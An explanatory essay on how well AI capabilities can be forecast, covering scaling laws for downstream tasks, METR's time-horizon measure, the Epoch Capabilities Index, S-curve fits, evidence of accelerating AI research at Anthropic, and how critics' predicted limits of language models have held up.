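Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed an earlier study's results on 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the others, scores got worse as the loss fell, rose and fell, varied too much, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden gain.

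Some of the other 61% may still be predictable. Lourie and colleagues counted sudden gains as irregular because an S-curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat start, but a forecaster with data from further up the curve might manage it. Still, anyone who picks one of the tasks in the study and assumes a smooth trend is more likely to be wrong than right.

The trend could also depend on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. Training losses on different collections of text are not comparable, so researchers measure all the models on the same validation text, which they keep out of training. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. With C4 as the validation text, both groups followed the same curve. With code in 100 programming languages as the validation text,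 the C4 models seemed to score much higher than RedPajama models with the same loss, but only because the C4 models were worse at predicting code, which mattered little for HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with one validation text and the C4 models with the other.

Small differences between experiments also mattered. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second project, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed between the two. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first project but none in the second, where the models' losses covered too narrow a range to reveal one.

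These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues, who found that loss predicted scores well when they kept the training text, how it was split into tokens, and the network design fixed. Lourie and colleagues compared models that differed in these respects, as models from different companies do. Their evidence comes from only two projects, and the largest models in the second had just 1 billion parameters. They expect that better measurement and fitting could make predictions more reliable.

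### Whether past gains predict future ones

A task's past gains, used instead of loss, were a poor guide to its later gains in published results for three families of models, according to *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 forum post. Among BIG-Bench tasks, the gain from a small model to a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher had no correlation with the gain from that version to the full 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Results were similar for MMLU and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, gains between the small and medium versions explained only 4% of the variation in gains between the medium and large ones.

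Commenters objected that scores on individual tasks are noisy, since many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. The author replied that noise alone would produce a negative correlation between successive gains. If the middle model scores too high by luck, its gain over the small model looks too large and the next gain looks too small.

Both points can be true, as some simple algebra shows. Suppose that each task has its own true gain, which is the same in both steps and varies between tasks with variance V. Each measured score also has independent random error with variance σ². The correlation between the two measured gains is then

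(V − σ²) / (V + 2σ²)

A test of 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points at a score near 50%. If true gains also have a standard deviation of 5 points, V equals σ² and the correlation is zero, even though the differences between tasks are perfectly consistent. With 400 questions per task, the standard error would halve and the correlation would be 0.5.

The author considered this explanation but thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel in every dataset. This is fair, but it doesn't rule out a combination of noise and S-curves. On an S-curve, a task that has just improved quickly may be near its ceiling, while one that hasn't improved may be about to. Commenters also noted that some of the smaller models performed at chance, so differences between their gains meant little. The analysis depends on a handful of models, and including more tasks doesn't change that.

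Its result therefore applies only to extending each task's most recent gain by one step. It is not evidence against predicting the average gain or fitting a curve through many models. It is a good reason not to assume that the tasks that improved fastest last year will do so again.

### Methods that predict scores better

Developers often predict benchmark scores in two steps. They first use training compute to predict the model's loss, usually on the right answers to the benchmark's questions. They then convert that loss into accuracy with an S-curve fitted to existing models. Meta used this method for Llama 3, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The method's weakness is that an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy. For the 30-token answer above,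 a predicted loss of 0.05 per token gives an accuracy of 22%. If the loss turns out to be 0.07, the accuracy is only 12%.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, skip the loss and fit a formula directly to accuracy:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For example, if ten times the compute halves the left-hand side, a model that scores 50% will improve to 71% after one tenfold increase and to 84% after a second. The researchers tested the formula on twelve benchmarks with models of up to 17 billion parameters. When they fitted it to the smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. Errors ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on mathematical word problems. They report that the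 formula extrapolated better than the two-step method on their data.

However, they fitted the formula without the runs that scored within five points of chance. It therefore predicts how an ability will improve once models have begun to show it, but not when they will begin to show it.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used existing models instead of training their own. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on common benchmarks and found that three underlying numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, this number rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

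Ruan and colleagues assume that the log-odds of success on a harder task, meaning the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are a weighted sum of these numbers. As the log-odds rise from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4, the success rate goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Steady progress in the underlying abilities can therefore look like a jump, especially when a family has only three or four models and none of them falls on the steep part of the curve. Combining many families fills in these gaps. Ruan and colleagues report that several supposedly emergent abilities then followed a smooth S-curve, which they could predict from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's scores on agent tasks, which require a series of actions, and describe the match as precise.

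This result is useful because agent tasks resemble real work more than exam questions do. But the method predicts agent-task scores from scores on simpler benchmarks. For a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster must first predict those benchmark scores, which brings back the uncertainty about future compute and how efficiently developers will use it.

Post-training further complicates all these methods, because most of the studies above concern models that have only been pre-trained. Ruan and colleagues were able to predict how much models would gain from reasoning before they answer, or from combining several attempts. But neither technique involves further training, so this doesn't show that pre-training results can predict what reinforcement learning will add.

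### A neural network that predicts scores

The formulas so far assume that scores follow a particular curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on data from 144 training runs of language models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. NeuNeu predicts a model's score on a task after a given amount of further training, using the model's past scores on that task and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 individual tokens of text.

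Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu on runs that were not in its training data, across 66 tasks. After the first 20% of each run, it predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve (a type of S-curve) that converts average loss into accuracy. The logistic curve had an advantage because the researchers gave it the true future loss, so its 3.56 points include no error from predicting the loss. NeuNeu also did better than the logistic curve on tasks left out of its training, even though the researchers had fitted the curve to those tasks.

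The errors are small partly because these models' scores don't vary much. On ARC Challenge, always predicting the average score in the training data gave an error of 5.3 points, compared with 3.2 for the logistic curve and 1.4 for NeuNeu. On BoolQ, NeuNeu's error was 5.3 points, not far below the 7.0 from predicting the average.

Hu and colleagues also tested which information mattered. A version that received only past scores achieved about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curve. Adding individual token probabilities provided the rest, but adding only their average didn't help. Two models can have the same average loss but be good at predicting different tokens. The average loss may therefore add little for someone who can already see how a model's score on a task is changing.

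NeuNeu is itself a statistical pattern-matcher, with no theory of why abilities appear and no preset shape for the curves. Its success shows that scores develop regularly enough for a network to learn the patterns from past runs and apply them to new ones. Its uncertainty estimates were also reasonably accurate, as 77.6% of the true scores fell within ranges that should have contained 80%. NeuNeu beat the standard formulas at this kind of forecast, which is evidence against requiring a theory before trusting any prediction.

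The test went beyond the training data in some ways. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, 12 times as many as any model in NeuNeu's training data, and another combined a transformer with a different type of network. On these unfamiliar models, the logistic curve's errors were about four times as large as on familiar ones, and NeuNeu's lead was widest. But 12 billion parameters is small, since PaLM had 45 times as many in 2022. All 66 tasks involve choosing among given answers, and Hu and colleagues warn that results may differ on tasks where a model writes its own answer.

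NeuNeu was also given the first fifth of every run it was predicting, so it only had to extrapolate by a factor of five in compute. A developer could use it to stop an unpromising run early. It can't yet predict what a model will be able to do before training starts, because there are no early scores to extend.

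## Whether the data can show when a trend will bend

NeuNeu extends the scores of a single training run. To predict when AI will finish a month-long project, forecasters have to extend a trend to models that don't exist yet, and most use either METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both series have risen for years. If either is about to level off, forecasters would benefit from seeing some sign of it in the data.

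### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. The model then attempts each task several times with tools, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

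p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Both models in the table have a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Length of task | Chance of success, b = 0.6 | Chance of success, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 75% |
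| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 20% |

Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

With h = 12 hours, this is 3 hours if b = 1 and 1.2 hours if b = 0.6. Someone who needs reliable work would much prefer the model with the steeper curve, though the two models look identical on the better-known chart.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as how long a model can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies across tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

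METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to get the trend. A straight line on this chart means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In the original data, from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was about seven months.

### How much depends on the tasks

In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged METR's task collection from 170 tasks to 228. Only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human times for just 5 of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. The new tasks changed the measured speed of progress, as the doubling times below show.

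| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR reused its old results for the oldest models instead of retesting them. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

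A handful of tasks can also greatly change a single model's measured horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks. When METR left out the 15% or so that are public, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, up from 0% to 50% for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate and treats the gap between the two horizons as a sign of how noisy the measure is.

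Some of these choices change a forecast much more than others. Suppose someone wants to know when the horizon will reach a working month (167 hours) and extends the line from the release of Opus 4.6.

| Doubling time | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 7 hours 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2027 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | July 2028 |

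The choice of starting point changes the date by two to five months, and the choice of doubling time changes it by more than a year. Even the latest date is less than two and a half years after the model's release, but it applies to well-specified tasks like METR's. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extending the chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research.

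### Errors that look like a bend

An error that inflates every model's horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up without bending it. Most of the errors METR has found make a bend harder to detect than that, because they mainly affect the newest models. Those models succeed at so many tasks that few hard ones remain to measure their limits precisely.

One such error comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes. Such failures would be very improbable under a steep curve, so the best fit is a flatter one, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by altering the results so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

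METR's program also mistakenly penalised steep slopes until March 2026, which flattened the curves further. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting used the same slope for every model, which suggests that the data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each.

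The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. Tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to be among the longest in the collection, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

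Timothy B. Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

A slowdown would be hard to spot for the same reason. METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. Suppose the horizon has been doubling every four months and progress stops. After four months, the best model is a factor of two below the trend line. If progress instead slows to one doubling every eight months, the gap takes eight months to reach a factor of two. A forecaster relying on one model at a time would therefore need most of a year to notice that the pace had halved. Comparing several models on the same tasks is more precise, because the intervals also account for how results might vary with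 an entirely new set of tasks, but it only helps if the tasks are hard enough. METR's collection had none longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR replaced this chart on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models did worse where the work calls for judgement. Longer tasks can reveal a bend that the old collection would have hidden. But the January update showed that changing the tasks can by itself alter the slope, so a difference between the old and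 new lines doesn't necessarily reflect a change in AI progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, doesn't depend on human times. Epoch AI collects models' scores on many benchmarks and estimates a capability C for each model, together with a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, so that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The index uses the same kind of curve as METR's, but a benchmark's difficulty is based on how models score on it. The index can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no useful benchmark in common. For example, a middling model can link them if it took the same easy test as the old model and the same hard test as the new one.

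The ECI has no natural unit, so it makes no sense to call one model twice as capable as another. This complicates any claim about a bend, because rescaling the scores can change the shape of the trend while keeping the models in the same order. For example, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 rise steadily, but their squares, 1, 4, 9 and 16, accelerate. The ECI scale is set so that a one-point gain always means the same gain in the log-odds of success on a given benchmark. That is a sensible convention, but a steady rise in the index doesn't mean that the models' usefulness is rising steadily.

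In a rough backtest, the index's earlier trend matched the score of GPT-6 Astra. With data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, around 90% faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the trend gives 166 for September 2026, thirteen months later, when OpenAI released Astra. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166.

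A forecaster working in early 2024 would have done much worse. The earlier rate was about 8 points a year, and GPT-4 had scored about 126 in March 2023, so the forecast for September 2026 would have been about 153, only slightly above GPT-5's score from a year earlier. Linear extrapolation worked here only with data from after the bend, and nothing in the data from before April 2024 showed that the bend was coming.

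Epoch AI found similar accelerations in three other measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning, so the speed-up may not extend to other work. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. That was too little to estimate the earlier rate of progress well, so Epoch could easily have missed an acceleration.

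### An S-curve with its bend in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data. Its inflection point, where the horizon gains the most hours per month, fell in June 2025, which implied that the trend had already bent. They wrote that their goal was to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to provide a rigorous forecast.

The data available at the time gave some support for expecting a slowdown. In METR's January table, the time horizon rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. If it had doubled every 89 days, it would have reached about 500 minutes.

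However, the result also depended on fitting the curve to the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its line to the horizon's logarithm. A fitting program typically minimises the sum of the squared errors. Suppose a curve predicts 4 minutes for an early model measured at 2, and 3 hours for a recent model measured at 6. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally because each prediction is wrong by a factor of two. In minutes, the errors are 2 and 180, so after squaring, the recent model counts 8,100 times as much. A fit in hours therefore almost ignores the early models and follows the last few, whose horizons were rising by a similar number of minutes each time, as an S-curve does near its inflection point. A fit in log-hours also has to match the earlier years of steady doubling.

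METR's margins of error are a reason to fit the trend to the logarithm rather than to minutes. One version of GPT-4 has an interval of 1.6 to 7.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5 has one of 170 to 729 minutes. The second interval is about 95 times as wide in minutes, but the ratio of upper to lower bound is nearly the same, at 4.7 for GPT-4 and 4.3 for Opus 4.5. A fit in minutes wrongly assumes that both models' errors are about the same size in minutes.

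The S-curve also has a consequence that people can check on METR's chart. If y is the horizon and K the ceiling, the horizon's percentage growth rate is

r × (1 − y/K)

where r is the rate at the beginning. At the inflection point, y is half of K, so growth has already fallen to half its initial rate and the doubling time has doubled. But METR's doubling time was shorter for models since 2024 than for models since 2023, and METR gives the lack of any slowing as its reason for not fitting an S-curve.

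Later measurements exceeded the level at which the curve should flatten. The leading models around June 2025 had horizons of 2 to 3.5 hours, so a curve with its midpoint there should level off at about 4 to 7 hours. On 20 February 2026, METR added Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon is 12 hours. That result alone was not conclusive, because the lower end of its interval was 5 hours and the estimate from the private tasks was just over 7. But Mythos followed within three months, at 16 hours or more, and METR has since found further growth using its new tasks.

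The S-curve was therefore wrong about the date of the bend. Its failure doesn't prove that growth is exponential, since an S-curve with a much higher ceiling would fit all of these results. It does support Ge, Bastani and Bastani's argument, even though the curve was theirs, because a few new models were enough to overturn a forecast that had fitted the old ones very well.

### A model with two S-curves

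The same paper's more careful model multiplies a base ability by a reasoning ability, each with its own S-curve, so their growth rates add. The failure of the single S-curve doesn't refute this model.

If each ability initially doubles every eight months, their product doubles every four months. When the base ability reaches 90% of its ceiling, it grows at a tenth of its original rate. Even if reasoning still grows at its original rate, the product then doubles only about every seven months. The product's growth slows further as reasoning approaches its own ceiling, unless developers find a third ability to add.

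Such a model can look exponential for years, because gains from reasoning replace gains from base ability as those level off. The version Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted stayed close to METR's line until about July 2026 and fell below it afterwards, so Opus 4.6 and Mythos don't count against it as they do against the single S-curve.

Later evidence shows no sign of the slowdown it predicts. GPT-6 Astra's ECI score in September was on trend, and METR still reported exponential growth on some tasks in November. But given METR's margins of error, a gradual slowdown might not be visible after only four months, and the new tasks make it hard to compare the newest horizons with the old trend line. If growth continues at the same rate well into 2027, the fitted version will be wrong.

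The model's defenders could then say that a new breakthrough had arrived. The paper allows for this, but the more freely anyone adds new components, the less the model predicts. To make the model useful for forecasting, its defenders would have to specify in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how often to expect one.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has suggested a default for people who have no theory of when a trend will end. They should expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend is t years old, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

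x / (t + x)

METR's series begins with models from 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is 2 / (7 + 2), or 22%, which is Alexander's figure. The chance that it ends within seven years is 50%.

The formula follows if the observer comes across the trend at a random point in its life, and so is as likely to be in its first tenth as in its last. A seven-year-old trend will end within two years only if its total life is less than nine years, which means that more than seven-ninths of it has already passed. The probability of that is two-ninths.

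People don't come across trends at random, though. METR published its chart when it had six years of data that lay close to a line, and it would have had little reason to publish a chart with no pattern. This makes it hard to know whether people usually see a trend near its beginning, middle or end.

The answer also depends on when the trend began. The faster trend since 2024 was about two years old in early 2026, so the formula gives a 50% chance of it ending within two years. The chance is 12.5% if the trend is instead the progress of neural networks since they took over image recognition in 2012. The formula provides no basis for choosing between these trends.

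Alexander's default also assumes that a trend becomes more likely to continue the longer it has lasted. Gompertz's mortality tables show the opposite pattern for people: the risk of death rises with age, so nobody expects a 90-year-old to reach 180. A trend that uses up a limited resource also becomes more likely to end as it continues. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion and that cost triples every year. After seven more years it would be $2.2 trillion, and someone who knew this would put the chance of the trend lasting that long well below 50%. A forecaster who knows what drives a trend should use that knowledge, and use Alexander's default only for the part they can't explain.

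The default is still a useful check on confident claims. It gives the seven-year-old trend only a 7% chance of ending within any particular six months, so anyone who claims it is bending now needs strong evidence, and the fit in hours was not strong enough. People who treat the trend as certain to continue to 2030 also ignore a large risk.

Alexander's formula estimates when a trend will end, but not whether growth will then speed up or slow down. METR's original trend, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, seems to have ended around 2024, when the horizon began to double faster.

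### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence of a recent upward bend comes from inside one company. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

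This finding depends heavily on the unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could describe the same data as a single jump at Mythos, with the old rate of progress before and after. The newer models raised Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump and a steeper slope can look alike for a while. If the old rate was 15 points a year, progress in the three months after a jump would add 3.75 points at that rate and about 7 points at 1.9 times that rate. The difference is smaller than the four-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Epoch's index. The three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, so they are useful evidence for a steeper slope, but a few more months of results would make the case much stronger.

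METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI systems for research, but calls that figure very uncertain. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic put more into its research, but those inputs would need to have grown faster than before, because a steady rise in computing power already helped produce the earlier trend. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thinks hiring, new data and a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that these factors can't explain why it has continued.

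That rules out the simplest version of the rival explanation. But the acceleration had lasted only a year, and a large gain from better data or a new training method could take that long to work through several models. The two explanations also overlap, because AI research assistants need computing power to run. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents cost $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. If Anthropic's spending has grown similarly, part of what METR credits to AI also reflects rapid growth in computing power, which could stop if money or chips ran short.

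Outsiders can't do much to settle this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. Readers can therefore give some weight to METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration, but they can't assess the argument themselves.

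METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was a quarter higher than METR's baseline, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. Staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

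Other companies' results show a smaller change. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster. The figures don't contradict METR's, because Epoch sees only public models and each company's index may use different benchmarks. A single company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals, even if the best models aren't improving any faster.

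The answer matters in practice to Anthropic, which has set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

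If AI did cause most of the acceleration, the trend could keep getting steeper, since each model would help build the next one sooner. It would stop getting steeper once a research step that AI can't speed up began to hold back the rest. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks.

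## How predicted limits of language models have fared

Critics who reason from how language models work have been predicting limits for years, and many of those predictions are now old enough to check. To judge one fairly, it helps to know when the critic made it, what task it concerned and which systems it covered. A critic who explains a failure already observed takes less risk than one who predicts it in advance. The claim that language models don't understand what they write can't be tested until someone names a task on which understanding would matter. Success by a reasoning model or a system with tools doesn't refute a claim about models trained only to predict text.

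Few critics wrote their claims to be scored, so most of the claims below meet only some of these conditions. The claims were also chosen from famous ones, and a claim can become famous because it failed badly. The share that failed is therefore not a fair estimate of how often this kind of argument fails.

### Early tests on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Bender and Koller made one unusually clear prediction about a specific task and type of system. After GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals", they argued that any model trained only to predict text would fail in the same way.

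Bender and Koller's prediction that a model trained only on text could not learn arithmetic failed quickly. GPT-3 learned only by predicting text, and Wei and colleagues' charts show that its larger versions could add three-digit numbers. Researchers usually included a few worked examples in the prompt, but these don't contain the answers to new sums, so most of the ability must have come from training. This weakens the defence that the examples gave GPT-3 more than pure text, which Bender and Koller had left open by suggesting that telling a model what a cue stands for might count as an additional signal.

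Bender and Koller's question about fighting off a bear with sticks is harder to score. GPT-2's suggestions included holding the sticks overhead and strapping them to the chest, but Bender and Koller gave no rule for marking an answer. A sensible reply from a current chatbot wouldn't settle whether they were right, because developers train chatbots on human ratings as well as text.

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested GPT-3 in August 2020. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. They published the full results separately, as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). There were 157 tests, and they ran most prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always giving its most probable continuation and once with some randomness. The model succeeded 71 times, failed 70 times and gave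 16 flawed answers, according to *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022).

Marcus and Davis warned that these tests were not a representative sample. They had designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that got reasonable answers, without recording how many they dropped. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the 45% success rate is a poor guide to how often GPT-3 failed in ordinary use.

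The wording of a prompt could also change the result. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a forum post, retries some of Marcus's examples and reports that GPT-3 handled all of them well. Its prompt described a conversation with Stephen Hawking, who answers even silly questions clearly and correctly. GPT-3 only continues text, so it might follow a bare question with a joke or bad fiction, but a correct answer is more likely when the text says Hawking is answering.

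*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, raised a different doubt about later reruns by asking whether OpenAI had fixed the answers to known questions. The post repeated a question about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had earlier invented absurd explanations for the correlation, but now it replied every time that there was no known reason for it. The same doubt applies to any rerun of a published prompt, and the prompts from 2020 have been public for six years.

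Marcus and Davis described an existing model, GPT-3, and didn't name a task that future models would fail, so they made no prediction that can be scored. Their results are still a fair record of some of GPT-3's weaknesses. In 2022, Scott Alexander used six of their prompts in arguing that AI was on a clear path to human-level ability. He was disputing the broader idea that such failures reveal a permanent flaw.

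### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet's distinction between having a skill and acquiring one implies that a system can do well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. The ARC-AGI benchmarks test this with puzzles that require little prior knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to another grid. In the third, the solver plays small games without instructions.

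Leading models scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 and above 90% in 2026, so the first score did not prove that language models could not solve such puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score was 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the same standard harness that September.

Changing the type of puzzle brought the best score back to almost zero, as Chollet's argument implies. But people who design a benchmark have a reason to choose tasks that current models fail, so a low starting score is partly due to how the tasks were chosen. The quick recovery counts against his view if the models got better at handling anything new, but much less if developers gave them practice on similar games. Outsiders don't know enough about the training to tell which happened. A model's score on an unfamiliar type of puzzle, before its developers have had a chance to prepare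 for it, would be better evidence than its score a year later.

### Small changes to familiar problems

Some researchers look for memorisation by slightly altering familiar problems. Bender and Koller describe an early case, in which Niven and Kao examined why BERT, a Google language model, did surprisingly well on a test of everyday arguments. When they added examples that negated one part of the originals, BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

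In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, into templates, so that a question about Anna's 12 apples might become one about Omar's 17 pears. They reported consistent drops in accuracy across 25 language models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 models with public weights. Versions of one problem tend to be easy or hard together, so fifty versions provide less information than fifty separate problems. With a method that allows for this, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Contrary to the claim in *GSM-Symbolic*, the new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals. The share of numbers below one cut-off differed by 12 percentage points between the two sets. Larger numbers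 accounted for four of the eight significant results. People also make more mistakes with larger numbers, so that part of the drop is not evidence of memorisation.

*GSM-Symbolic* reports lower scores for nearly all of its 25 models, and a drop that recurs this widely can be convincing even if it is too small to be significant in any one model. But the models all faced the same new problems, with the same larger numbers, so their results aren't 25 independent confirmations. The models whose scores did change also had different weaknesses, which "lacks genuine reasoning" describes poorly. Długosz found that some lost track of which quantity was which, some made arithmetic errors, and some had trouble doing two things at once.

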